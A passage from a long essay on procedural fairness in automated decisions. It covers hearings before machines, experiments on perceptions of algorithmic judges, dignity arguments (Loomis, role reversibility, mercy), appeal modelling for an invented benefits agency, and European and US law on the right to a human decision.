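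Anyone who supports compulsory review because it gives people a voice has a better option. The agency can hear everyone who wants to speak before it refuses their claim, without letting caseworkers change decisions for people who have said nothing.

The test can still overlook people whose cases are unusual. In *Mathews* the Court said that procedures should reflect the risk of error in most cases, not in "the rare exceptions". At the agency, a conversation would probably help claimants with rare illnesses, whose cases the system handles badly, far more than other claimants.

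Automation may also remove the safeguards that made a hearing seem unnecessary. Eldridge received reasons and a summary of the evidence and could answer them. A claimant refused because of a score that nobody can explain has nothing specific to answer. *Adaptable Due Process* reports that automated eligibility decisions are hard for welfare recipients to challenge and that cuts to legal aid have left few of them with a lawyer. It argues that courts may need to weigh the *Mathews* factors again. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) adds that automated systems combine individual decisions with rulemaking. Agencies used to make rules publicly and then hear individuals on how the rules applied to them. If the rule is now a weight inside a model, a claimant may get a hearing about her own file but no chance to contest the weight.

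### Whether a machine can hear anyone

So far the listener has been a caseworker, but a system could also conduct the conversation, which would cost less and might reduce mistakes. The legal theorist Lon Fuller described adjudication as a process that lets the people affected present proofs and reasoned arguments, and thought that anything that destroys the meaning of this participation destroys adjudication itself. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) applies this to machines. If a machine cannot respond to reasons, nobody can really argue a case before it.

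The argument clearly applies to older systems. Burgess's parole table counted only 21 facts, so a prisoner with a good argument about a twenty-second could not have changed his score. For systems that handle language, Chen and colleagues cite tests in which adding ungrammatical distracting text to a passage cut the accuracy of some programs from over 75 per cent to 7 per cent. A program misled this easily has probably not understood what it read.

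Those tests date from 2017. Language models can now take in a rambling account in ordinary speech, ask about its gaps and explain how it bears on a legal condition. In the simulated consultations that Emanuel and his co-authors cite, physicians rated Google's program well above human doctors at drawing out a patient's complaints. An agency can also test whether such a model responds to reasons. It could take a claimant's account, change one fact that matters in law, such as how far she can walk, and check whether the decision changes as it should. It could then change something irrelevant, such as her accent or how politely she speaks, and check that the decision stays the same. A model must pass both tests, because one that gave way to anyone who pleaded hard enough would not be responding to reasons. The agency could run thousands of these tests on a model, but it could not test caseworkers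 this way because they would remember the claim from the first time they decided it.

A model that passed the same test as a person would provide evidence and influence at least as well. It is less clear whether it could provide recognition. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron holds that legal procedures respect people by treating them as having a view of their own to present. One view is that this respect comes from the institution that built the hearing and binds itself to the result, in which case the listener need not be human. The opposing view is that respect is an attitude of one person towards another, so a claimant talking to a model has nobody in front of her who could respect her. Better language models cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what recognition is.

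### Experiments on machine judges

Chen and colleagues tested how people react to hearings before a machine. In September 2020, 1,710 American adults each read a story about John Smith, who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drug charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He always lost. The researchers randomly varied whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision was reached. They described both kinds of decider as highly competent. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people and only the bail story. The table shows how much each feature changed the average rating:

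| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a person | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing before a person | +0.47 | +0.36 |
| Hearing before an algorithm | +0.13 | +0.23 |
| Decision that people can follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

People thought the algorithm less fair, but they still saw some value in a hearing before it. Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in benefit between a hearing before a person and one before an algorithm. The benefit was smaller before the algorithm in both studies, though, so there may be a modest difference that the experiments could not establish. In the second study, an algorithm that held a hearing scored about 4.3 for fairness, compared with 4.6 for a person who held none. An algorithm that held a hearing and also gave a decision people could understand scored roughly the same as a person who did neither.

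The researchers also estimated why people preferred the human judge. Perceived accuracy explained about 29 per cent of the gap, and perceived thoroughness explained 27 per cent. Whether the judge understood John's perspective explained 12 per cent, and whether John felt he had a voice explained only 2 per cent. These estimates assume that nothing else shaped both people's beliefs about the judge and their ratings of fairness, an assumption the data cannot test. If it holds, much of the preference for human judges might disappear once people learned that a system made fewer mistakes.

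The participants were judging a stranger's case and had lost nothing themselves. In the camera story, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm, and few people would now consider that the best a machine can do. Many more people have since talked to language models, which may have made them more comfortable making their case to a machine or more aware of how machines fail. The experiments also measured only whether people thought the procedure was fair, but a procedure that seems fair can still mistreat people.

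### Hearings that change nothing

Lind and colleagues found that people judge a process fairer if they get to speak, even too late to affect the decision. A dishonest agency could exploit this by phoning every refused claimant, listening patiently and changing nothing. Language models would make the calls very cheap. If the calls led 100 wrongly refused people to drop challenges they would have won, 100 more mistakes would stand while the agency's fairness ratings improved. Critics of procedural justice therefore have reason to worry that being heard makes people accept bad decisions.

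People sometimes notice when a decision-maker only pretends to listen. Chen and colleagues cite Tyler's finding that voice conveys respect only if people experience their participation as meaningful, and Avery and Quiñones's finding that when people had little influence, speaking up made them judge the procedure less fair. But this protects only those who realise that nobody is listening, and a skilful imitation of listening would fool the others.

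An agency can hear a claimant after its decision is final without deceiving her. If she knows the decision is final, she may still want to tell the agency that it was wrong, and what she says may lead its engineers to correct the system for the next person with her illness. The agency wrongs her if it lets her believe that she can still change her own result. But telling her the truth is not enough to give her a full hearing. Recognizing her as someone whose account counts seems to require that her account could change something, even if only the rule.

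An agency could show which kind of conversation it offers by publishing how often it changes a refusal afterwards. In the invented example, 1,200 of the 10,000 conversations turn a refusal into an award. If almost none did, while independent checks kept finding wrongful refusals among the people who had spoken, the agency would be calming claimants without taking account of what they said.

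## Dignity: being judged as a person by a person

Someone can have a full hearing and still feel that nobody judged her as a person. People often call this an affront to dignity, but they use the word for at least four separate claims about decisions by machine:

1. Individual attention: an institution owes each person a judgement of her own case, and not only of the class she belongs to.
2. Understanding: a grave decision should come from someone who grasps what it means to the person.
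3. Role reversibility: the judge should be someone who could stand in the subject's place.
4. Respect: an institution that lets a machine sort people expresses disrespect for them.

Mashaw's dignitary case for due process is largely about letting people take part in the hearing. These four claims are about who or what decides afterwards, so they might justify keeping a person in the decision even if a machine could conduct a perfect hearing.

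### The case and the class

In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to judging individuals by group rates. He argued that even if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes offend again, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80 per cent chance of doing so. In his view, that delinquent will either offend again or not, depending on his own life. Meehl answered that someone who must play Russian roulette just once should still prefer the revolver with fewer bullets.

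The philosopher Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), comes close to Allport's position when she writes that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. This is wrong about prediction, since a patient considering an operation has good reason to ask how many earlier patients survived it. But her demand for a judgement about one's own case, rather than a report on similar people, can also be a point about fairness. People can avoid burdens that follow from their own choices, but not those that follow from what others did. On this view a court should not lengthen a man's sentence because his parents separated, even if the separation helps to predict crime, so accepting the view means deliberately giving up some accuracy.

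The Wisconsin Supreme Court faced a version of this complaint in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis was sentenced to six years in prison and five of extended supervision for fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The charges arose from a drive-by shooting. The sentencing judge cited his scores from COMPAS, a commercial set of tools for predicting reoffending. Its fullest assessment covers topics such as a defendant's friends, schooling and upbringing. Loomis argued that the scores were based on data about other people and so denied him an individualised sentence.

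The court rejected the argument. It accepted that a sentence might be open to challenge if the score had determined it, but held that a judge could use the score alongside other evidence. It required that courts receive written warnings about the tool's shortcomings, and said judges should feel free to disagree with it. The warnings may not achieve much. Solove and Matsumi report in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024) that the required warnings had no significant effect on participants' decisions in an experiment. Freedom to disagree does not fully solve the problem either. If a factor that should not count against Loomis raises his score, the judge needs to ignore the score, not merely give it less weight.

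Loomis also objected that COMPAS treated men and women differently. The court replied that men reoffend more often, so a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both groups. Suppose that prisoners with a certain record include equal numbers of men and women, and that 40 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women reoffend. A score that ignores sex is still based on a group, now a larger one that includes both sexes, and it puts everyone's risk at 30 per cent. A parole board that releases only people with a risk below 25 per cent will then keep all the women in prison, partly because of how often the men reoffend.

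Giving people individual attention still involves generalising about them. It can mean excluding some facts from the decision, which a legislature can require of a system as easily as of a judge. It can also mean being open to a fact that no category covers, as in Meehl's example of a man whose broken leg keeps him from the cinema trip a formula predicted. Either requirement is a reason to have a human decide only if people meet it better than the system does.

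### Someone who understands what the decision means

Susienka's argument does not depend on machines making mistakes. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People deserve what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which is due to them simply as moral agents, whatever their merits.
2. Some decisions cut to the core of a person's life, such as a life sentence or a refusal to cover life-saving treatment. Recognition respect then requires somebody to understand the stakes for that person, endorse the decision and bear its moral weight.
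3. An AI can produce a result, but it cannot do these things, because it lacks self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability.
4. A person whose grave decision comes only from an AI therefore goes without respect that she deserves, even if human experts would have reached the same result.

Susienka applies this mainly to people who already have duties to the person the decision is about, as doctors have to patients and judges to defendants. The concern remains even when the decision is correct, so it is separate from finding someone to blame for a mistake.

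In principle, keeping a human judge for the sake of dignity need not reduce accuracy. A judge could study the system's reasons, meet the defendant and endorse the proposed sentence because she is convinced that it is right. But her endorsement means little unless she can withhold it, and if she can, she might wrongly override the system. Susienka doubts that reviewers would often override an AI, given the pressure to conform.

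If the argument is right, much of what human officials do now is also wrong. A caseworker who checks 20 claims a day has about 20 minutes for each, and may apply the rules without thinking about anyone's life. A judge bound by a mandatory sentence may understand what it will do to the defendant but have no power to change it. Susienka could consistently reply that these officials also fail in their duty, but then replacing them with a system would take away very little of what the argument is meant to protect. An agency that wanted to offer people that kind of judgment would have to give its staff fewer cases and more time for each.

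The duty would take less staff time if it applied only to decisions that go against people. Nobody needs to take personal responsibility for awarding a benefit, so caseworkers could check only the proposed refusals.

Susienka also thinks that handing over grave decisions degrades the people who used to make them. Judges who must apply a law to a person in front of them keep asking whether the law is right, and citizens who stop taking part in such decisions may lose their sense of responsibility for their society. Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* (2026), distinguish the worth every human being has from the standing that comes with a role. They argue that technology cannot reduce the first but can reduce a judge's standing, especially if she no longer has to give reasons. A society may want to protect both judicial standing and civic habits, but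 a prisoner could fairly object to a wrong decision if his case had been left to a judge to keep judges in practice.

### A judge who could be in the defendant's place

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) expect the argument that humans catch machines' errors to weaken as technology improves. They base their case for human judges on democratic equality, a reason that would hold even if machines decided better. In a democracy, they argue, people who make decisions should be subject to the same kind of decisions, so that judge and judged could in a meaningful sense change places. A juror who votes to convict knows that a jury might one day try her. They think this knowledge makes a verdict an act of self-rule and not simply something done to the defendant. They conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots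 can also be defendants.

Deportation is a hard case for role reversibility. A judge who is a citizen cannot be deported from her own country, yet few people would say that only foreigners may decide deportation cases. One could reply that she might have been born elsewhere, but by that test any human could stand in anyone's place, and role reversibility would require little more than that judges be human. Many existing judges would fail a stricter test.

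Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversibility serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. One such end might be to stop judges from favouring people like themselves. A human judge may be careless about evictions if she could never face one herself. A machine has no home or social class to protect, although its training data may reflect the prejudices of people who do. If the aim is to prevent favouritism, an institution can test the machine for it.

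Henderson and Brennan-Marquez have since tied their view to mercy. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), they argue that a judge who could be in the defendant's place is better able to show mercy, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody can automate it even in principle. *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), UConn School of Law's summary of a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, gives part of the reason. Justice is about what people deserve, whereas mercy is by definition undeserved, so legal rules cannot fully explain it. If a programmer wrote a rule that identified everyone who should receive mercy, those people would have a claim to it, and it would no longer be mercy.

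Still, prejudice can easily guide a power that no rule can explain. A judge may more easily imagine herself in the place of a defendant who resembles her son. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that removing officials' discretion can make people freer and more equal, because it leaves them less exposed to domination. A defendant who hopes for mercy depends on a stranger's goodwill, and some would find that more degrading than being subject to a fixed rule.

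### What people report about respect

The fourth claim is that being sorted by a machine is insulting in itself. An institution can insult people without giving them a worse result, just as a doctor can insult a patient by prescribing the right drug without looking up. If everyone knows that serious matters get human attention, a person whose case gets none may reasonably conclude that her case does not matter.

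For *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues asked 19 people in Britain to think aloud about invented cases in which a computer had decided against someone. The cases involved loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. The title comes from one participant's objection. Others found the decisions impersonal, or complained that nobody could negotiate with the computer. But one approved of a loan refusal because the explanation told the applicant what would have changed the result. Another thought it made little sense to judge a computer that only followed instructions.

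The same researchers then ran online studies with 325 and 65 people, mainly to compare ways of explaining a decision. These studies provide no figures on indignity, partly because pilot participants had found it hard to apply questions about personal treatment to a computer. The project shows that some people describe machine decisions as demeaning. Because it included no cases decided by a human, it doesn't show whether they would have found the same refusal from a bank clerk less demeaning.

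Chun, De Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *What algorithmic evaluation fails to deliver*, made that comparison with American participants. In their first study, people who had recently had a job interview with an AI or with a person on Zoom rated how respectful and how unbiased it was. The second study recruited people whose application had involved both kinds of evaluator, and randomly assigned them to recall one or the other. In the third, people imagined a performance report by an algorithm or a manager, about either themselves or another employee. Average ratings, from 1 to 5, were as follows:

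| Study | Respect, AI | Respect, person | Lack of bias, AI | Lack of bias, person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job interview, AI or person (197 people) | 3.91 | 4.61 | 3.88 | 4.39 |
| Job interview with both (195 people) | 3.80 | 4.30 | 3.68 | 3.96 |
| Imagined performance report (403 people) | 2.59 | 3.53 | 3.23 | 3.48 |

In the first two studies, the gap in respect remained after the researchers adjusted for perceived bias, while the gap in perceived bias disappeared after they adjusted for respect. This suggests that feeling disrespected is more than a suspicion of bias, but it is not conclusive, because the two ratings were closely related and the researchers could not assign either at random. A fourth study traced the lack of respect to a belief that the AI had not properly considered people's individual characteristics. If so, a system that visibly responded to what each person said might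 make people feel less disrespected.

People who had dealt with an AI interviewer still rated it well above the middle of the scale, and only the imagined report fell below the middle. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but dealing with an AI may be less insulting than imagining it. *Grading by AI makes me feel fairer?* reports that college students thought AI grading was fairer than grading by teachers, apparently because they found it more transparent.

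These results make it hard to argue that a machine decision always expresses disrespect. What an act expresses depends partly on convention and partly on the reason for it. An agency may show that it cares little about claimants if it adopts a system to save money, but may show that it does care if it adopts the same system to stop wrongful refusals. Keeping caseworkers who are less accurate than the system would also express an attitude towards claimants, and a claimant they wrongly refused might not find it respectful.

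### Contempt, shame and wrongful detention

Human judges can be prejudiced or cruel, so a person may lose more dignity before a human than before a machine. A claimant who has to describe her incontinence may prefer to tell a machine, because it cannot look embarrassed or gossip. Susienka accepts that people who have suffered biased treatment might choose an AI judge and does not propose to stop them.

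Solove and Matsumi use the name "Awful Human Argument" for the claim that machines should make decisions because people decide badly. They answer that human failings do not show that a machine would do better, because the machine may be doing a different task. A machine can forecast reoffending, but it cannot determine how much the forecast should affect a defendant's sentence. They also think inconsistent bias does less harm than consistent bias. A job applicant rejected by one prejudiced manager can apply elsewhere, but if every employer uses the same biased system, they will all reject her.

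The first answer is strong for sentencing, where there may be no correct number of years. It is weaker where the law defines the question, as with a benefit claim. The second is a reason not to use a single system everywhere, but it doesn't help a prisoner who cannot choose another parole board. Solove and Matsumi add that machines leave out whatever is hard to quantify. That is a fair criticism of COMPAS, but language models can now read both a prisoner's letters and his scores.

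Susienka replies that turning to AI because officials are unfair means giving up on making them fairer. This may be a good reason to keep training judges. But a fairer next generation of judges will not help a defendant who appears before a prejudiced judge this year.

Dignity can also be a reason against human judgement. A person wrongly held in a cell loses her privacy, her work and most of her power over her own day. If human judges wrongly detain more people than a system would, their errors harm dignity as well as accuracy. Defenders of human judges then have to show that the benefit to the dignity of everyone judged by a human outweighs the harm to the dignity of the additional people wrongly detained.

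### Four decisions

The claims are stronger for some decisions than for others. The table shows where each one is a reason for a person to make or confirm the decision.

| | Tax refund | Cancer scan | Parole hearing | Killing in war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual attention | No | No, if the system uses her history | For facts the system misses | For signs of surrender the system misses |
| Understanding | Only if a refusal would ruin her | For treatment, not for the reading | Yes, before a refusal | Yes, when ordering the attack |
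| Role reversibility | No | No | Through mercy | Through mercy |
| Respect | No, unless it implies fraud | Weakly | Yes | Yes, but civilian safety matters more |

A tax refund depends on figures that a system can check, and almost nobody feels insulted when software calculates it. An accusation of fraud is different because it is a judgement of a person's character and may leave them in debt.

Whether a scan shows cancer is a factual question, and the answer does not depend on anyone's opinion of the patient. The fact that a radiologist can get cancer too does not help her see a tumour. The claim about understanding applies later, when someone tells the patient the result and helps her choose a treatment.

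All four claims have some force at a parole hearing. The forecast of reoffending is only part of the decision, since someone must also judge how much risk justifies keeping a person in prison. Suppose a system recommends that 400 prisoners stay, of whom 100 would have kept parole. A board interviews all 400 and may release people but may not detain anyone whom the system would free. It releases 60, of whom 25 keep parole and 35 violate it. Needless detentions fall from 100 to 75, and no prisoner is worse off for having met the board. But total errors rise by 10, because the 35 violations outnumber the 25 needless detentions avoided. The arrangement gives prisoners attention, understanding and a chance of mercy, but some of the violations may harm other people.

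War is the hardest test, but Susienka sets it aside, partly because soldiers often lack the time or calm to take back control from a weapon. The laws of war generally permit attacks on enemy fighters as members of a class, whatever each has done, but forbid attacks on those who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Individual attention therefore matters most for recognizing these people, and a machine might do that better than a frightened soldier. Artillery crews already kill people they never see, so requiring someone to consider each death separately would condemn much of ordinary warfare. The understanding claim can still require a commander to grasp what the weapon is likely to do before she orders its use.

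Soldiers who could shoot each other had role reversibility, because each was exposed to the kind of decision he made, but a drone pilot on another continent has already lost most of it. Mercy is a better reason to want a person involved. A soldier may hold fire on an enemy he could lawfully kill, while a weapon built to attack every lawful target never will. But a civilian near the fighting has an overwhelming interest in the use of whichever weapon is least likely to kill her by mistake. If that is the autonomous weapon, it would be odd to tell her that her dignity requires one controlled by a human.

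## Contesting a decision and the legal right to a human

Contestability is the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. A claimant wrongly refused benefits can ask the agency to look again, but nobody can appeal against a weapon's fatal mistake. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) argues that the US government should require contestability whenever an agency uses automation to decide about individuals. Contestability is different from voice. If a caseworker phones a claimant after a final refusal, she has voice but cannot contest the decision. If she can tick a box to have her file checked again, she can contest it without speaking to anyone.

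### What a challenge needs

A claimant needs notice, reasons, a forum and a reviewer with the power to change the result. The woman with multiple sclerosis has to learn that the agency refused her, that a system played a part and that she can appeal. Landau and colleagues also want agencies to notify the public before they adopt a system, so that advocates can object to its design before it harms many people. If the agency tells her it refused because she can walk 200 metres, she knows to send her neurologist's records. She also needs somewhere to send them and a reviewer who can reverse the refusal, unlike the Connecticut clerk who could not accept a digital insurance card.

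*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes a scheme by Lyons and colleagues in which an institution settles in advance what people may contest, who may contest it, who is accountable and what kind of review follows. The paper also argues that the burden of proof should fall on whoever runs the system. That would be a large change for benefits claims, where claimants normally have to show that they qualify. As a compromise, the claimant could have to prove the facts of her illness, and the agency could have to prove that its system applies the law correctly.

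Landau and colleagues list several ways a decision can go wrong, and appeals catch some better than others. If the agency has false information about a claimant, she is probably the best person to notice. If the programmers misread the law, her lawyer may be able to tell from the reasons given for the decision. But if the system learned from unrepresentative records, no one can see the error in a single file, because the pattern appears only across many claims.

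### Reasons written by a machine

Law has long required officials to give reasons. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) argues that the main purpose is to restrain the official, who cares about her reputation and about what a higher authority will think of her decision. An automated system has no reputation to protect, so having to give reasons will not restrain it in the same way. But the claimant needs reasons for a different purpose, which is to know what she would have to disprove.

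A language model could write 52,000 refusal letters, each giving reasons in plain words and in the claimant's own language. But a letter might cite a claimant's walking distance when a gap in her medical records decided the result, and her appeal would then address the wrong point. People also give reasons that were not the real ones, and Huq doubts that machines are generally more opaque than human minds, which nobody can inspect directly either.

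An agency can at least check a machine's reasons by experiment. It could take 1,000 refusals, change the facts cited in each letter so that the claimant meets the legal conditions, and run the system again. If 950 of the decisions change, the letters are mostly reliable. If only 400 change, 600 claimants received reasons that would not have helped them. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted a similar idea in 2025, in a case where a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of how the check had used personal data, and that it might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result.

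Landau and colleagues add that a system must be able to reproduce its decision when someone challenges it, so the agency has to keep records of the exact version it used. This is harder with language models, which can give different answers to the same file. The agency could make the model give the same answer every time, but that might hide the inconsistency. If ten runs would produce seven refusals and three awards, the claimant has a good reason to ask for a closer look.

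### Fixed rules and open standards

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that the United States should give people an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to regulating systems as a whole. They classify such rights in two ways. A contestation rule sets out the details in advance, such as deadlines, while a contestation standard merely states that people may contest a decision and leaves the details for later. Either kind can be purely procedural, or it can also establish grounds on which a challenge should succeed. The benefits agency could have any of the four combinations:

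| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Procedure only** | A claimant may appeal within 60 days, and the agency must answer within 30 | A claimant may contest a refusal |
| **Procedure and grounds** | The same deadlines, and the agency must reverse a refusal that rests on another person's records | A claimant may contest a refusal and must win if it was unreasonable |

American credit card law comes close to the bottom left-hand cell of the table. A customer has 60 days to dispute a billing error, the card company must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and the law defines what counts as an error. A standard is more adaptable than a rule, but it usually lets the institution that made the decision design the appeal process. When an agency has tens of thousands of claimants, most of them without lawyers, a rule is probably better because claimants can see whether the agency has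 broken it.

### Appeals in the benefits agency

The system refuses 52,000 of the 100,000 claims, 4,000 of them wrongly. Suppose that half of the 4,000 appeal, along with 2,600 of the 48,000 people whom the system was right to refuse. Caseworkers then have 4,600 appeals to review, instead of the 100,000 claims they would check under compulsory review. The results depend on how well they can tell sound appeals from unsound ones:

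| | Sound appeals granted | Unsound appeals granted | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful awards | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No appeals | 0 | 0 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Reviewers grant 80% of sound and 10% of unsound appeals | 1,600 | 260 | 2,400 | 2,260 | 4,660 |
| Reviewers grant 40% of each | 800 | 1,040 | 3,200 | 3,040 | 6,240 |

Appeals reduce errors when reviewers are more than 1.3 times as likely to grant a sound appeal as an unsound one, because there are 1.3 unsound appeals for every sound one. Under compulsory review, caseworkers had to be nearly 16 times as likely to overrule a wrong output as a right one. The threshold is lower for appeals because claimants decide whether to appeal. Reviewers also have a better chance of reaching 80 per cent if appellants send new evidence, because otherwise they are reading the same file as a more accurate system.

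Appeals also avoid the main complaint against compulsory review. A caseworker who sees only refusals can't take an award away from someone who qualifies, so allowing appeals leaves no qualified claimant worse off. The extra mistakes are awards to people who don't qualify, and taxpayers pay for them.

An agency cannot judge its reviewers by how often they reverse refusals. In the example, careful reviewers reverse 1,860 of the 4,600 refusals and careless ones reverse 1,840, about 40 per cent in both cases. The careless reviewers do no better than a lottery among the appellants. Even so, an agency that considers a wrongful refusal more than 1.3 times as bad as a wrongful award would prefer the lottery to having no appeals.

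Huq doubts that the right people will appeal. People with weak cases would come forward too, and wealth, education or social class might be a better predictor of who appeals than the merits of the case. If a tenth of all refused claimants appealed, whatever their merits, there would be 400 sound appeals and 4,800 unsound ones. The careful reviewers would then correct 320 mistakes and add 480, raising the total to 6,160 errors. The objection is serious, but a person claiming disability benefit usually knows a good deal about how ill she is, even if she doesn't know the legal test. The gain from appeals depends on how much that knowledge affects her decision to appeal.

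Even if appeals reduce errors overall, they may help better-off people more. Landau and colleagues point out that low-income people find it hard to contest government decisions because they cannot afford lawyers, the paperwork is burdensome and they cannot easily take time away from work or caring for relatives. Suppose 1,000 of the wrongly refused claimants are fairly well off and 800 of them appeal, while 3,000 are poor and 1,200 of them appeal. After careful review, 36 per cent of the better-off group would still be wrongly refused, compared with 68 per cent of the poor group. Both groups gain, but the appeals procedure introduces an inequality that the system did not create.

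Language models could narrow the gap by helping people write appeals, though they would help people with weak cases too. If 3,000 wrongly refused claimants and 12,000 others appealed, careful reviewers would bring errors down to 4,800, but would have to read more than three times as many appeals. An agency can also use the appeals it receives to help people who did not appeal. If many successful appeals involve the same rare illness, it can reopen every refusal of someone with that illness.

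### Three rights under one name

Laws and guidelines that promise a "right to a human decision" can mean quite different things by it. *The right to human decision* separates a right to contest a machine's decision before a person, a right to opt out in favour of a person, and a right to exclude machines from some decisions entirely. It reports that political bodies with jurisdiction over most of the world's population have endorsed the idea in some form. At the benefits agency, the three would have very different consequences:

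| Right | Errors a year | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Contest to a person | 4,660 to 6,240 | Who appeals and how well reviewers judge |
| Opt out to a person | 4,600 to 6,400 | Who opts out |
| Exclude machines | 10,000 | Nothing the claimant does |

The opt-out figures assume that a tenth of claimants choose a caseworker. Errors rise to 6,400 if they are a random tenth, but fall to 4,600 if they are the tenth with rare illnesses, the same as if the agency sent those claims to caseworkers itself. An opt-out can therefore be as good for accuracy as an appeal, but only if claimants know how the system performs for people like them. For that, the agency would have to publish the system's error rates by illness.

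Excluding machines makes most sense when a legal right includes human judgement. Huq finds it hard to see how a machine could take over the jury's role in a criminal trial if the US Constitution does not let a judge do so. A disability claimant has no comparable reason to want the agency to exclude an automated system, and exclusion would prevent her from choosing it if she trusted it more than a human official.

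### Europe's Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The European right began with a French law of 1978, which forbade courts and officials to base certain judgements of people's conduct on automated profiles alone. A 1995 European directive required member states to create a similar right, but Huq finds it had little practical effect. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, replaced it and gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

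There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let people obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide suitable safeguards of its own. The limits are tighter for sensitive information such as health records, which a disability benefits agency would need to use. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, calls the article a "qualified prohibition". On that reading, an organisation may not use a purely automated decision outside the exceptions, even if nobody objects.

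The article applies only to "solely" automated decisions. Official guidance says that a person must have meaningful involvement for a decision to fall outside it, but Huq notes that the GDPR does not explain how to assess this. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, notes that under the UK version of the law, human review can determine whether a decision counts as solely automated and can also be a safeguard that the law requires. This gives agencies an incentive to have a caseworker glance at each refusal, because doing so may exempt them from the rule and its duty to let claimants contest the result.

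The Court of Justice made this escape harder in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German company, sells credit scores to banks. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA declined to give details. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, but the bank did not know how the score worked. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The applicant could then invoke Article 22 against SCHUFA, which had the information.

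The ruling leaves the difficult question of how to tell whether people are simply following an accurate system. Compulsory review at the benefits agency changes at most 5 per cent of the system's proposals. Caseworkers might simply be following the system, but careful caseworkers would also agree with it most of the time, since it is right about 94 per cent of claims. An agency could get better evidence by planting some mistakes and measuring how often caseworkers accept them.

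*Another View on Article 22 GDPR* also distinguishes a system that merely fails to select someone for an opportunity from one that flags, downgrades or penalises her in a way that affects her later chances. It treats only the second as significant enough for Article 22. It holds that explanations are necessary but not enough without real oversight and a right to challenge the decision.

### Oversight rules and recent changes

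The EU's AI Act, by contrast, mainly places duties on the companies that build high-risk systems and the organisations that use them. High-risk systems include those that assess benefit claims, creditworthiness and job applicants. Builders must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The Act generally requires this kind of supervision rather than a person's approval of each decision. It also gives people a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in certain decisions about them.

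*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) finds that neither law does enough to address the quality of human oversight. Some critics doubt that people can provide that oversight at all. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules for systems of this kind from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

The Commission's wider package, the Digital Omnibus, also proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. The change would have let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit. The EU's data protection authorities said the change needed clarification, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue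 opinion on Digital Omnibus*. By March 2026, a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to have dropped the restructuring of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations with the European Parliament come next. Until the two agree on a final text, the existing Article 22 remains the law.

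The United Kingdom has moved further from a general prohibition. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows organisations to make most significant decisions by machine if they inform people and let them put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act keeps stricter limits for decisions based on sensitive data, so many disability claims would still receive more protection than loan applications.

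The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22. Landau and colleagues wanted binding federal standards that built on a 2023 executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Some states give consumers a right to opt out of certain automated decisions. California's regulations, which businesses must follow from January 2027, combine two forms of the right. People can opt out of automation in significant decisions, such as those about loans and jobs, but a business generally doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision. Judging by the invented agency's figures, replacing the opt-out with an appeal is sensible if the reviewers are good.

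### Huq's case against a general right

Huq considers four justifications for a right to a human decision, the first of which is accuracy. Huq replies that US constitutional law does not guarantee each person a correct result, only a procedure that keeps errors acceptably rare. Even criminal courts convict some innocent people. Over many cases, machines often make fewer mistakes than people. Machines may make more mistakes about one racial group than another, which Huq takes seriously, but people can do the same and make more mistakes overall.

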